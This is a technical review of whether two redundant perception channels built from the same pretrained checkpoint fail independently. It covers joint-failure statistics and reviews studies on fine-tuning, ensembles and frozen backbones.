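# Making two perception channels fail independently when both would start from the same pretrained weights

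## Two channels on the same pretrained weights, and how shared failure is measured

When no single component is reliable enough, engineers add redundancy by installing two or more that do the same job, so that the system fails only if all of them fail together. In machine perception the duplicated component is a channel, which is one complete path from sensor input to decision. For example, a car might carry two neural networks that each detect pedestrians, and brake if either reports one. The car should then miss fewer people, but it also brakes for the false alarms of both channels. A single network that takes in both camera images and lidar points (distances measured by laser) counts as one channel, because it makes one decision and that decision can be wrong.

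In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimated that human drivers in Germany cover at least 250 million kilometres for each death they cause. They concluded that collecting and labelling enough data to show directly that an automated driving perception system does better was largely infeasible. Redundancy attracts engineers because it seems to offer a way around this problem. If two channels fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same case is the product of their separate failure rates. A target of one failure in 100 million cases then requires each channel to fail less than once in 10,000, which testers can check by counting failures.

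That argument depends on the two channels failing independently, and the common practice of starting both from the same pretrained weights undermines that independence before either has processed an image from its own task.

### What the two channels may share

A modern vision network consists of a backbone, the large early part that turns raw input into features (a long list of numbers describing the image), and a small task-specific head that turns the features into an answer. Teams rarely train the backbone from scratch. They download a checkpoint, a saved set of trained weights, and continue from there. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) gives the economic reason, which is that training such a model takes so many resources that it only makes sense if the model has many uses. Its example is BERT, a language model downloaded 24 million times in one month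 of late 2022.

For images, too, only a few pretrained backbones are commonly used. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an audit of networks that outline polyps, tumours and organs in medical images, used 11 public backbones in its main comparison, but they came from only eight families. A backbone's name may not show which others it is related to. RAD-DINO, a radiology backbone, descends from DINOv2, a general-purpose backbone from Meta, and the small and base versions of DINOv2 both learned from the same larger network. So two teams with separate budgets and no contact can each choose a backbone on its merits and end up with the same weights or closely related ones.

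Checkpoints differ in their pretraining objective, the task the network was first trained on. In supervised pretraining, the network learns to predict labels that people have given the images. The common versions of ResNet and DeiT learned this way from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories. Self-supervised pretraining uses the images alone. MAE blanks out most of each image and trains the network to fill in the gaps, while SimCLR trains it to match two altered copies of the same photograph. Contrastive image-text pretraining, the method behind CLIP and ALIGN, trains a network to match pictures to their captions. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) uses "contrastive" for both SimCLR and CLIP. Both methods pull matching pairs together and push the others apart, but SimCLR uses no captions.

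A team with a pretrained checkpoint can freeze the backbone and train only a final linear layer on its features (linear probing), or it can continue training all the weights on the target task (fine-tuning). It can also train from scratch, starting from random weights. Bommasani and colleagues ran all three on the architecture CLIP uses, so their scratch-trained networks had the same design as the others but different starting weights.

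The link between shared weights and shared failures is easiest to see when the backbone is frozen. Each head computes its answer only from the backbone's features. If the backbone gives a crouching child and a litter bin identical features, every head gives the two the same answer, and retraining the heads cannot separate them. Fine-tuning the backbone can in principle fix this, provided that the fine-tuning data include crouching children.

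Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study the more general question of how often several models built from one dataset all err on the same point, which they call the conjunctive error. They separate two causes. Some errors come from chance within a training run, and a rerun with a new random seed may well correct them. Others come from the data. In their example, the shared sample includes no one from a rare group of qualified people, so nothing in the data distinguishes the group, and all the models may reject the same person. Rerunning the training does little in that case, and only more independent data helps. A pretraining set shared by both channels is like that sample, at least for whatever the later training does not cover.

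### The joint failure rate

Let F₁ equal 1 when channel 1 fails on a case and 0 when it does not, and define F₂ in the same way for channel 2. The averages of F₁ and F₂ are the failure rates p₁ and p₂. The product F₁F₂ equals 1 only when both channels fail, so its average is the joint failure rate, J. Independence would make J equal to p₁p₂, and the covariance of the two indicators measures the departure from that:

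cov(F₁, F₂) = J − p₁p₂

An indicator with average p has standard deviation √(p(1−p)). The failure correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which is the ordinary Pearson correlation applied to zeros and ones (statisticians also call it the phi coefficient). Solving for J gives

J = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The term p₁p₂ is the rate at which the channels would fail together if their failures were independent. The rest of the expression comes from their tendency to fail on the same cases.

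If a pedestrian detector has two channels that each miss 1 object in 100, their equal miss rates simplify the formula to J = p² + ρp(1−p), which is 0.0001 + 0.0099ρ.

| Failure correlation ρ | Joint failure rate | Objects both channels miss, per million | Share of channel 1's misses that channel 2 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 199 | 2% |
| 0.25 | 0.0026 | 2,575 | 26% |
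| 0.6 | 0.0060 | 6,040 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 10,000 | 100% |

The right-hand column gives the most intuitive reading of ρ for two equally good channels. ρ is the probability that channel 2 also misses an object that channel 1 has missed, apart from the one percent expected by chance. At ρ = 0.6, channel 2 catches only about 4 in 10 of the objects that channel 1 misses. A ρ of 0.01, which would count as no correlation in most fields, already doubles the rate at which both channels miss an object, compared with independent channels.

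The doubling is mild only because each channel's failure rate, 1 in 100, is high. For small p, as Gottschalk and colleagues note, the formula is close to J ≈ ρp + p², so two channels fail together almost as rarely as independent ones only if ρ is about as small as p. Two independent channels that each fail once in a million cases would fail together once in a trillion. With ρ = 0.01 they fail together about once in 100 million, ten thousand times as often. As long as ρ stays at 0.01, adding the second channel can cut the failure rate by a factor of 100 at most, however good both channels become. Gottschalk and colleagues add that correlations this low are rare in nature, and that showing one from test data is a large undertaking.

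### When a lower correlation buys nothing

It would be natural to rank designs by ρ and pick the lowest. The trouble is that changes which make channel 2 more different often make it less accurate as well, as happened when Gottschalk and colleagues gave two small networks separate training data. Suppose the pedestrian detector stands at ρ = 0.6 and a team replaces channel 2 with a network of some quite different origin, which misses 2 objects in 100. To find out how far ρ must fall before the pair is as safe as it was, hold J at its old value of 0.00604 and solve the formula for ρ:

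break-even ρ = (J − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)) = (0.00604 − 0.0002) / 0.01393 ≈ 0.42

This is the break-even correlation. A team that used the new network to cut ρ from 0.6 to 0.45 would have made the detector slightly worse, because the joint rate would have risen from 0.0060 to 0.0065. When failures are rare, the break-even ρ is approximately the old ρ divided by the square root of the factor by which channel 2's misses have grown, and this approximation is nearly always good enough. By this rule, ρ must fall by about 30 percent if the misses double and by half if they quadruple.

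Part of the fall comes free, moreover. Two channels cannot fail together more often than the better one fails at all, so J is at most p₁ when channel 1 is the better. Putting J = p₁ into the formula gives the largest correlation that two unequal channels can have:

largest ρ = √( p₁(1−p₂) / (p₂(1−p₁)) )

With channel 1 fixed at 1 miss in 100 and a starting correlation of 0.6, the two limits come out as follows.

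| Channel 2 misses | Break-even ρ | Largest possible ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 2 in 100 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 4 in 100 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 10 in 100 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

Suppose channel 1 misses 1 object in 100 and channel 2 misses 10 in 100, including every object that channel 1 misses. Channel 2 is then worthless as a backup, because the joint miss rate is 0.01, the same as for channel 1 alone. Yet ρ is only 0.30, half the 0.6 of the equal pair, even though that pair misses far fewer objects. ρ also has almost no room to be negative when miss rates are low. If each channel misses 1 object in 100, ρ cannot go below about −0.01, the value it takes when the channels never fail together. A markedly negative ρ is possible only when the networks err often.

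The share of channel 1's misses that channel 2 repeats remains a valid measure when accuracy changes, because J is p₁ times that share. The new channel 2 therefore breaks even on the joint rate if it catches 4 in 10 of the objects that channel 1 misses, no matter how many other objects it misses.

### Converting between the measures that studies report

Researchers who compare models are rarely trying to measure a safety system, and many report something other than J or ρ. A reader who knows the two error rates can convert these results to J or ρ.

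Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues use error inconsistency, the share of cases on which exactly one of two models is right. They are interested in ensembles, which combine the answers of several models, and the cases that only one model gets right are those an ensemble can win back. The sum p₁ + p₂ counts every joint failure twice and every lone failure once, so error inconsistency is p₁ + p₂ − 2J, and therefore

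J = (p₁ + p₂ − error inconsistency) / 2

Bommasani and colleagues divide the observed joint failure rate by the rate expected under independence. Inaccurate models will often fail together by coincidence, and the division is meant to take that out. Their measure, the homogenization ratio, is J/(p₁p₂), which in terms of ρ equals

1 + ρ√( (1−p₁)(1−p₂) / (p₁p₂) )

For example, if two image classifiers are each wrong on 25% of images and their error inconsistency is 0.20, their joint error rate J is (0.25 + 0.25 − 0.20)/2 = 0.15. Independent classifiers with the same individual error rates would have a joint rate of 0.0625, so the homogenization ratio is 0.15/0.0625 = 2.4, and ρ is (0.15 − 0.0625)/0.1875, or about 0.47.

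The ratio also has a maximum, 1 divided by the larger error rate, so the maximum changes with accuracy. Bommasani and colleagues give a toy case in which two models both fail the same two people out of four, so the overlap is complete and the ratio is 2. In the pedestrian detector, complete overlap would give a ratio of 100, and a ratio of 2 corresponds to ρ = 0.01, which is hardly any overlap. A homogenization ratio is therefore close to meaningless for a safety case unless the error rates are reported with it.

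Choi and colleagues report ρ, the average pairwise correlation between models, along with an effective pool size, M/(1 + (M−1)ρ), where M is the number of models. Two channels at ρ = 0.6 have an effective size of 1.25. Choi and colleagues caution that this size expresses an equivalence of variance and is not a count of independent models. It cannot replace J, because it leaves out how often the channels fail. They also report κ, a chance-corrected score of how often two models are right or wrong together, which equals ρ when both models have the same error rate.

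All of these measures make the two channels look more independent when channel 2 gets worse. In the break-even replacement above, the detector misses exactly as many objects as before, but ρ drops from 0.60 to 0.42, the homogenization ratio falls from about 60 to about 30, and error inconsistency rises from 0.008 to 0.018. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues guard against this by mostly comparing models with 74 to 78 percent accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy differences still have a small effect within that range, since a model at 78 percent paired with one at 74 percent must have an error inconsistency of at least 0.04 and a ρ of at most 0.90.

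### Why a correlation at high error rates does not carry over to low ones

The error rates in these experiments are much higher than those of a safety channel. The networks of Gottschalk and colleagues were wrong on about 10% of handwritten letters and 30% of small photographs. Choi and colleagues call a segmentation a failure when its score falls in the worst third of all scores, so their overall failure rate is high by construction. There is no mathematical justification for using a ρ from such an experiment in the formula with a much smaller p. The value of ρ depends on which errors a network makes, and further training removes some kinds of error sooner than others.

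Suppose neither channel can detect half a percent of pedestrians, perhaps because they wear black on unlit roads, and the channels fail independently on the rest. When each channel misses 25 pedestrians in 100 overall, the correlation ρ between their misses is about 0.015, and a tester would probably call the pair independent. Both teams then improve their networks until each misses 1 in 100. The undetectable pedestrians now account for half of each channel's misses, and ρ has risen to 0.50.

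The correlation ρ can also fall as the channels improve. Suppose a quarter of the pedestrians in a test appear at night, and each channel misses 80% of those, independently of the other, and none by day. Each channel then misses 20% overall, and ρ is 0.75. If both teams add night images to their training data until their channels miss 1% at any hour, independently, ρ falls to zero. An early measurement can therefore be much too low or much too high for the finished system, and applying it to that system means guessing which errors will remain.

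There is limited evidence for the pessimistic case. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were, and found ρ near 1 where the networks were most confident and around 0.25 where they were least confident. It seems that when the networks were confident, the errors they still made were mostly shared. However, the confident groups contain few errors, and ρ is undefined in a group with none, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact figures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate language models agree more often when both are wrong, but this measures agreement on a particular wrong answer, not ρ. Benchmark results at 25 errors in 100 cannot establish whether perception networks behave the same way at 1 error in 100.

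## Two channels fine-tuned from one checkpoint

The redundant design that takes the least work fine-tunes one checkpoint twice on the same task data. The two channels then differ only through the random seed, which sets the starting weights of each new head, the order of the training images and how they are cropped. A team that wants more difference can also vary the training recipe, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the number of epochs (passes through the training data) and the augmentation (random distortions of the images). This design needs one extra training run, so it is the baseline that the other designs have to beat.

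### The pretraining basin

A network's weights can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the loss (the quantity that training reduces) as the height of the ground at that point. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, studied where fine-tuning leaves a network on this landscape. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on photographs, clip art and quick drawings, each sorted into 345 categories, and on chest X-rays labelled for five diseases. They also trained the same architecture from scratch on each task.

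Their main test mixes the weights of two finished networks, Θ and Θ̃, in varying proportions:

Θ(λ) = (1 − λ)Θ + λΘ̃, with λ running from 0 to 1

Every value of λ gives a new network, which Neyshabur and colleagues ran on the test images without further training. Mixtures of this kind usually perform badly, even when both end points are good. Accuracy fell sharply between two networks trained from scratch, even when both had started from the same random weights. It did not fall between two networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint, and some of those mixtures were slightly better than either end point. The researchers conclude that starting from the checkpoint puts both runs in the same flat region of low loss, the pretraining basin. On clip art, the two fine-tuned networks ended up 178 units apart in weight space, compared with 822 for the two trained from scratch. *Chair Segments* (2020) found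 the same contrast in networks that outline chairs in images.

Networks fine-tuned on different data also stayed in one basin. When Neyshabur and colleagues interpolated between the weights of a network fine-tuned on photographs and one fine-tuned on drawings or clip art, accuracy rose in the middle of the path. Two channels fine-tuned on separate training sets could therefore still end up in one basin. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026), a paper on language models, presents the shared basin as a theorem. But it is an experimental finding, and it no longer holds at a high enough learning rate, as the experiments below show.

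### How often the fine-tuned pair fails together

Two networks can be close in weight space and still err on different images, so the basin alone does not settle how useful the second channel is. Neyshabur and colleagues also counted mistakes. For clip art, the accuracies they report imply a test set of about 14,700 images, which is enough to turn the counts into failure rates. (The appendix defines its two columns of solo mistakes the wrong way round for this task, and the accuracies show which is which.)

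| Pair of networks, clip art | Error rates | Joint failure rate | ρ | Share of the first network's errors that the second repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fine-tuned from one checkpoint | 25.7%, 25.4% | 21.5% | 0.79 | 84% |
| Both trained from scratch | 41.7%, 42.1% | 36.4% | 0.77 | 87% |
| One fine-tuned, one from scratch | 25.7%, 42.1% | 22.1% | 0.53 | 86% |

The two fine-tuned networks were both wrong on 21.5% of images, compared with the 6.5% expected if they had failed independently. The second network was right on only about one in six of the images the first got wrong.

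Surprisingly, the scratch-trained pair had practically the same failure correlation as the fine-tuned pair, even though its networks were far apart in weight space with a high barrier between them. Neyshabur and colleagues list "make different mistakes" among the properties of scratch-trained networks, but the clip art counts don't support that. Since these two networks shared only their architecture and training images, most of the overlap in their failures probably comes from the images, for example from ambiguous pictures. The comparison can't rule out a contribution from the shared checkpoint, because the two values of ρ come from very different error rates and each row covers only one pair.

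Replacing one fine-tuned network with a scratch-trained one cut the correlation ρ from 0.79 to 0.53 but raised joint failures by 3%, because the new network was so much less accurate that ρ had to fall to 0.49 for the pair to break even. Of the 3,784 images the first network got wrong, the scratch-trained network classified 521 correctly and a second fine-tuned copy classified 619 correctly. Neyshabur and colleagues inspected the images and found that those only the fine-tuned network got wrong were mostly ambiguous, while those only the scratch-trained network got wrong included many easy ones.

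The chest X-ray results were different because the scratch-trained network was about as good as the fine-tuned one. For all five diseases, fine-tuned pairs repeated each other's errors more often than scratch-trained pairs did, by about two to four percentage points. Replacing the second fine-tuned network with a scratch-trained one reduced joint errors for four diseases, by 2%, 4%, 6% and 19%. Part of the 19% reduction comes from better accuracy, since the replacement made 13% fewer errors than the network it replaced. For the fifth disease, the replacement made 35% more errors, and joint errors rose by 6%. Neyshabur and colleagues' X-ray counts don't match their stated accuracies for any single test-set size, so the counts can be used for these comparisons but not to calculate ρ.

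### One checkpoint against several of the same kind

Two channels fine-tuned from one checkpoint might share blind spots because of pretraining in general or because of the particular weights they started from. Separating these effects requires several checkpoints pretrained in the same way from different random starts. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues, 2023) used two such sets of five ResNet-50 checkpoints, one pretrained on ImageNet with labels and the other with BYOL, a self-supervised method. The target tasks were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and SUN-397 (scenes in 397 classes).

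Each ensemble averages the predictions of five networks. A local ensemble comes from fine-tuning one checkpoint five times, and a global ensemble comes from fine-tuning each of the five checkpoints once. The table gives their accuracy in percent, along with that of StarSSE, which, like a local ensemble, needs only one checkpoint.

| Pretraining | Target task | Local | StarSSE | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
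| Supervised | CIFAR-10 | 97.52 | 97.39 | 97.69 |
| Supervised | CIFAR-100 | 85.65 | 86.30 | 86.82 |
| Supervised | SUN-397 | 62.23 | 64.20 | 64.65 |
| Self-supervised | CIFAR-10 | 97.97 | 98.06 | 98.14 |
| Self-supervised | CIFAR-100 | 87.33 | 87.63 | 88.10 |
| Self-supervised | SUN-397 | 65.77 | 66.37 | 67.04 |

The global ensemble did better every time, by 0.17 to 2.42 points. The individual networks were equally accurate in both kinds of ensemble, so the gain must come from the networks in the global ensemble differing more from each other.

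Ensemble accuracy does not determine the joint failure rate. The average of two networks can be right when both are wrong, for instance when each ranks the correct class second behind a different wrong one, and it can be wrong when one of them is right. Sadrtdinov and colleagues also report how often two networks give different answers, as a percentage of the worse network's error rate. With the supervised checkpoints on CIFAR-100, this score was 60 for pairs from one checkpoint and 83 for pairs from different checkpoints. Each network erred on 15.5% of images.

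These scores put a floor under the joint failure rate. Two networks disagree when exactly one of them is right, and also when both are wrong in different ways, so error inconsistency is at most the disagreement rate. With equal error rates p and disagreement rate D, that gives

J ≥ p − D/2

For one checkpoint, D is 0.60 × 15.5%, or 9.4%, so J is at least 10.9% and ρ at least 0.64. For separate checkpoints, J is at least 9.1% and ρ at least 0.51. If failures were independent, J would be 2.4%. If double errors with different answers make up the same share of disagreements in both cases, separate pretraining cut joint failures by at most a sixth, but the data are not enough to test that assumption. Still, it seems clear that most of the overlap remains when each channel gets its own checkpoint from the same pretraining method.

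Pretraining the extra checkpoints did not take much compute at this scale. Sadrtdinov and colleagues used about 8,000 GPU-hours to pretrain five BYOL networks and five small transformers, roughly 800 GPU-hours each. Most teams don't have the compute to do the same with a large backbone, and Sadrtdinov and colleagues left the global ensemble out of their CLIP experiment because it would have taken too much.

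On chest X-rays, starting from separate checkpoints made almost no difference. The disagreement score was 42 for networks from one supervised checkpoint and 44 for networks from different ones, and the ensembles performed similarly. The networks were wrong on nearly half of the images, which is consistent with the data and labels causing most of the shared errors on that task.

### Raising the learning rate, and why the basin is hard to leave

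If ordinary fine-tuning keeps the channels close together, larger training steps might push them apart. Sadrtdinov and colleagues first tried this with snapshot ensembles. This method fine-tunes a network and saves a copy, then repeatedly raises the learning rate, lowers it gradually and saves another copy. Higher learning rates spread the snapshots further apart, but test accuracy fell from cycle to cycle while accuracy on the training images stayed level or rose, so the networks were overfitting (fitting the training images at the expense of new ones).

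StarSSE keeps the large steps but removes the accumulation. It fine-tunes one network normally, makes several copies, and trains each copy separately for one cycle of raising and lowering the learning rate. Each copy is therefore only one cycle away from the first network, and the copies surround it like the points of a star. The table shows results for CIFAR-100 with self-supervised checkpoints, with learning rates and epochs given as multiples of the values that work best for ordinary fine-tuning.

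| Five networks | Learning rate | Epochs | Accuracy of one network | Disagreement score | Accuracy of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, one checkpoint | ×1 | ×1 | 86.0% | 66 | 87.3% |
| StarSSE, small steps | ×0.25 | ×1 | 86.0% | 39 | 86.4% |
| StarSSE, best setting | ×4 | ×0.5 | 85.8% | 72 | 87.6% |
| StarSSE, large steps for longer | ×4 | ×4 | 83.7% | 82 | 86.2% |
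| Ordinary fine-tuning, five checkpoints | ×1 | ×1 | 86.0% | 80 | 88.1% |

When the StarSSE networks were trained with large steps for longer, they differed from each other as much as networks from separate checkpoints, but they lost more than two points of accuracy, and their ensemble did worse than plain fine-tuning. At the best setting, the networks were still in the pretraining basin.

The usual explanation is that the checkpoint holds knowledge from ImageNet that a network cannot learn from the smaller target dataset, and nothing in the target loss penalises the network for forgetting it. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found support for this when they reran the most aggressive snapshot ensemble with a penalty for moving away from the first fine-tuned network. The average accuracy of its members rose from 82.5% to 85.7%, and that of the ensemble from 85.6% to 87.3%. The global ensembles show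 that other basins contain equally good networks, but networks reach those basins through pretraining. Sadrtdinov and colleagues leave open whether a cleverer method could reach another basin from a single checkpoint.

Snapshot ensembles did best when small, which is encouraging for a two-channel system. With two networks they sometimes matched the global ensemble. Their weak point is unfamiliar input. On CIFAR-100 images corrupted by noise, compression and similar damage, the StarSSE ensembles did worse than ordinary fine-tuning because the individual networks degraded faster. Corruption also hurt the plain baseline. Two networks fine-tuned from one supervised checkpoint were both wrong on at least 30% of the corrupted images, compared with at most 15.5% of the clean ones.

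### Varying the recipe, or the pretraining, when data are scarce

Varying the training recipe between runs is a milder change than raising the learning rate. When Sadrtdinov and colleagues drew the learning rate, number of epochs, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and augmentation at random around their best values, the local ensemble's accuracy on SUN-397 rose from 65.8% to 66.5%. On CIFAR-100, no combination added more than 0.3 points. Global ensembles also improved, so the gap between local and global ensembles remained.

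In *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) compared these sources of difference when labelled data are scarce, using 19 classification tasks with 1,000 training images each. They started with 15 "generalists", ResNet-50 networks pretrained from different random starts on all of JFT-300M, Google's large labelled image collection. They added 244 "experts" specialised on parts of JFT to this pool, and built a separate pool of 50 experts from ImageNet-21k.

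Fine-tuning hundreds of networks for every task would take too much compute, so they ranked the networks by how often a training image's nearest neighbour, in the network's own features, had the same label. They fine-tuned the best 15 networks with four training schedules each, then built an ensemble of up to 15 members by repeatedly adding the fine-tuned network that most improved the result on held-out images. The comparison ensembles, built from a single generalist network, had the same budget of 60 fine-tuning runs. Average accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

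| What differed between the members | All 19 tasks | Natural photographs | Specialised images | Structured scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.6 | 77.8 | 83.6 | 57.9 |
| Random seed | 74.9 | 78.5 | 85.9 | 66.2 |
| Augmentation | 73.7 | 80.6 | 86.8 | 61.2 |
| Learning rate and other settings | 75.6 | 80.1 | 85.6 | 66.6 |
| Pretraining (generalists and experts) | 76.8 | 82.6 | 85.8 | 67.2 |
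| Pretraining and augmentation | 77.6 | 82.7 | 86.4 | 68.7 |

Ensembles of models with different pretraining beat the best single-checkpoint ensemble by 1.2 points on average. The advantage was large for natural photographs, where the pool contained relevant experts, and nearly absent for specialised images such as satellite pictures and tissue slides, where varying the augmentation of one generalist model did best. When Mustafa and colleagues trained on ImageNet and tested on altered versions of it (corrupted images, artwork, video frames), the expert ensembles led by 2.2 points on average.

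Most of the experts were not independent. Mustafa and colleagues made them by training a generalist for two more epochs on a slice of the pretraining data. Even so, an ensemble of experts alone reached 76.4% accuracy, against 76.5% for one drawn from the 15 separately pretrained generalists. If that result carries over to pairs, a team with access to the pretraining data could get much of the benefit of a second pretraining run from a short one. The experiment does not show that it does, because Mustafa and colleagues report only the accuracy of whole ensembles, without the error overlaps or disagreement rates needed to calculate J or even a lower bound on it.

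A later test with three encoders chosen for their different pretraining objectives showed a smaller gain. The *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) reports that an ensemble labelling outdoor scenes pixel by pixel scored 75.40% on the test set, compared with 75.12% for its best member.

### Large backbones since 2024

Recent work on large vision backbones has mostly tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need, starting from the single checkpoint that is usually available. In *Ex Uno Pluria*, Nam and Lee (2024) fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet once, then stored its weights at low precision by rounding each one at random to one of its two nearest permitted values. Repeating the rounding gives a slightly different network each time, so the ensemble members need no separate training. At five bits per weight, the ensemble had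 an error rate of 13.7%, against 13.8% for the original network. At four bits, the members differed more and the error rose to 15.0%.

In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix into a set of directions and a strength for each direction. They froze the directions and let each ensemble member train its own strengths, starting from random changes of about 1%. On backbones including DINOv2, they report performance comparable to an ensemble of separate networks while adding less than 1% more parameters. This suggests that the separate networks are probably not very different from one another. That is an inference, because the comparison covered accuracy and calibration (whether a network's stated confidence matches how often it is right), and neither shows which images two members both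 get wrong.

For two identical backbones, the best direct measurement of joint failure is still the 2020 clip art experiment, which used a ResNet-50 that was wrong on a quarter of its images. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) shows heavy overlap at a much lower error rate, though with six different backbones. All six fine-tuned models were wrong on the same 52 of 1,600 test images (3.25%), while the best ensemble of them was wrong on 4.25%.

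The fine-tuning recipe matters far more for accuracy than the seed does. *Is a CNN-Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model* (2026) measures accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a diseased image above a healthy one. A chest X-ray backbone called EVA-X-S reached about 0.828 when fine-tuned with a recipe that suited it, and this varied by roughly 0.001 across three seeds. With the recipe that the study used for its ImageNet backbones, the same checkpoint reached only 0.798. A team that gives its second channel a different recipe for diversity can therefore end up with a much weaker channel.

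## Freezing the shared weights or fine-tuning them

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether models fail together most often when they share frozen pretrained weights, less often when those weights are fine-tuned, and least often when the models are trained from scratch. For images, this ordering did not hold. It had seemed likely because two channels with the same frozen backbone compute identical features from every image, while fine-tuning changes those features and training from scratch does not use the checkpoint.

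### The face experiment

Bommasani and colleagues built pairs of classifiers for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs annotated with attributes such as hair colour. In each pair, one classifier detected earrings and the other detected necklaces. They built the pairs in three ways: training a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) from scratch on CelebA, fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's frozen features, or fine-tuning CLIP. They trained all the networks for the same number of epochs, ran each method with five random seeds, and calculated the homogenization ratio for each pair.

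They predicted that the ratio would rise with the amount of shared weights. Probed classifiers share the whole backbone, fine-tuned ones share only their starting weights, and scratch-trained ones share none. Probing did give a higher ratio than fine-tuning, but training from scratch gave the highest of all. The paper plots the ratios without printing their values, so readers can see the order but can't convert the gaps into joint failure rates.

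To explain this surprising result, Bommasani and colleagues conjecture that the shared training data mattered more than the shared weights. The networks trained from scratch had seen only CelebA, and both could pick up the same quirks of that dataset. CLIP had already learned from a far larger set of captioned web images, which may have kept the models built on it from relying on those quirks.

Their experiments on tabular data, such as census records, give this some support. They trained simple classifiers for several tasks, either all on the same examples or each on a separate sample from the same source. Sharing the examples generally raised the ratio, even though the error rates were nearly identical. There were exceptions, and the difference shrank as the datasets grew.

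The ratio can also rise, regardless of the weights or training data, because the features the two classifiers detect tend to occur together. Suppose 20% of the people in a test wear earrings, 12% wear a necklace and 6% wear both. If an earring classifier and a necklace classifier always output "no", each fails on exactly the people who wear its kind of jewellery. They fail together on 6% of people, against the 2.4% expected under independence, so the ratio is 2.5 even though neither has learned anything. A weak classifier that outputs "no" whenever it fails to detect the jewellery would show a milder version of the same effect.

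Bommasani and colleagues checked whether their group-level ratios merely track accuracy, and found almost no linear relationship between the two across the 45 image systems. This makes a simple accuracy effect less likely, but the check can't separate overlap in the labels from overlap in what the networks learned.

In the face results, the ratios were much higher for individuals than for groups sorted by hair colour or beard. A tester who compared failure rates by group would have missed most of the overlap, which is visible only in a record of both channels' answers on each case.

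### RoBERTa and the 0.08 percent

The text experiment varied how much of a shared network changes. Bommasani and colleagues adapted RoBERTa, a language model, to four standard classification datasets that included film reviews, news articles and hate speech. They again used linear probing and fine-tuning, and added BitFit, which trains only the bias parameters (the constants that each layer adds to its sums). These make up 0.08% of the weights, so networks adapted with BitFit still share the other 99.92%.

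BitFit's homogenization was about the same as that of full fine-tuning, and probing was the most homogeneous of the three. The number of shared parameters therefore does not by itself determine shared failure, since BitFit shares almost as many as probing does. BitFit probably differs from probing because the bias parameters it trains are spread through the whole network. Small changes to them alter which units respond to an input, and therefore the features, while probing leaves every feature as it was.

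*LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), a paper on uncertainty estimates, describes an ensemble whose members share one frozen backbone and each train their own small matrices to modify it. On iNat 2017, a large set of nature photographs, the four-member ensemble reached 49.3% accuracy. When the shared backbone was also trainable, accuracy fell to 44.0%, which still beat a single network. The paper's hypothesis is that training the shared backbone reduces the influence of each member's own matrices until the members behave like one network. This design differs from two separately fine-tuned copies because all the members trained the same backbone. As in the previous result, a small set of weights that could change the features had a larger effect than its size would suggest.

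The text experiment is less informative about redundant channels than the face experiment. The four datasets contain different texts, so no two classifiers received the same input. Bommasani and colleagues therefore grouped the texts by gender and tested whether the classifiers did worse on the same group. Two channels could both do worse on one group and still never miss the same case.

### When both channels do the same task

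Redundant channels learn the same labels, which changes the comparison most for frozen backbones. Two earring probes are used to extract the same information from the shared features, unlike an earring probe and a necklace probe. Training a linear layer on fixed features with the usual classification loss is also a convex problem, so the loss has no separate local minima. Long enough training approaches the same solution from any random start, particularly when a penalty on large weights makes that solution unique.

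Experimental results are consistent with the theory here. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) reports in a footnote that two linear classifiers trained on the same data are so similar that their diversity is negligible, so its reference point for diversity is two classifiers trained on different random halves of ImageNet. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), a paper on satellite and aerial images, makes the same argument about several heads on one frozen backbone and calls the outcome diversity collapse. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) names highly correlated predictions as the main worry with both probing and light fine-tuning.

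In practice, then, two frozen channels with the same training data are one channel computed twice, with a failure correlation close to 1.

This also means that the ordering from the face experiment, where the scratch-trained pair overlapped more than the probed pair, can't carry over to redundant channels. On a single task, the probed pair overlaps almost completely, while in the clip art experiment of Neyshabur and colleagues, ρ was 0.77 for the scratch-trained pair and 0.79 for the fine-tuned pair. Freezing both channels is therefore the worst of the three options, and the choice between fine-tuning and training from scratch depends mainly on accuracy.

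A team can make two frozen channels differ by building their heads differently. CLIP can classify without task training because its text encoder turns each class name into a vector that serves as the classifier for that class. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* compared this zero-shot head with a trained linear head on the same frozen backbone and found that their predictions differed on both familiar and shifted images, though this does not guarantee fewer joint failures.

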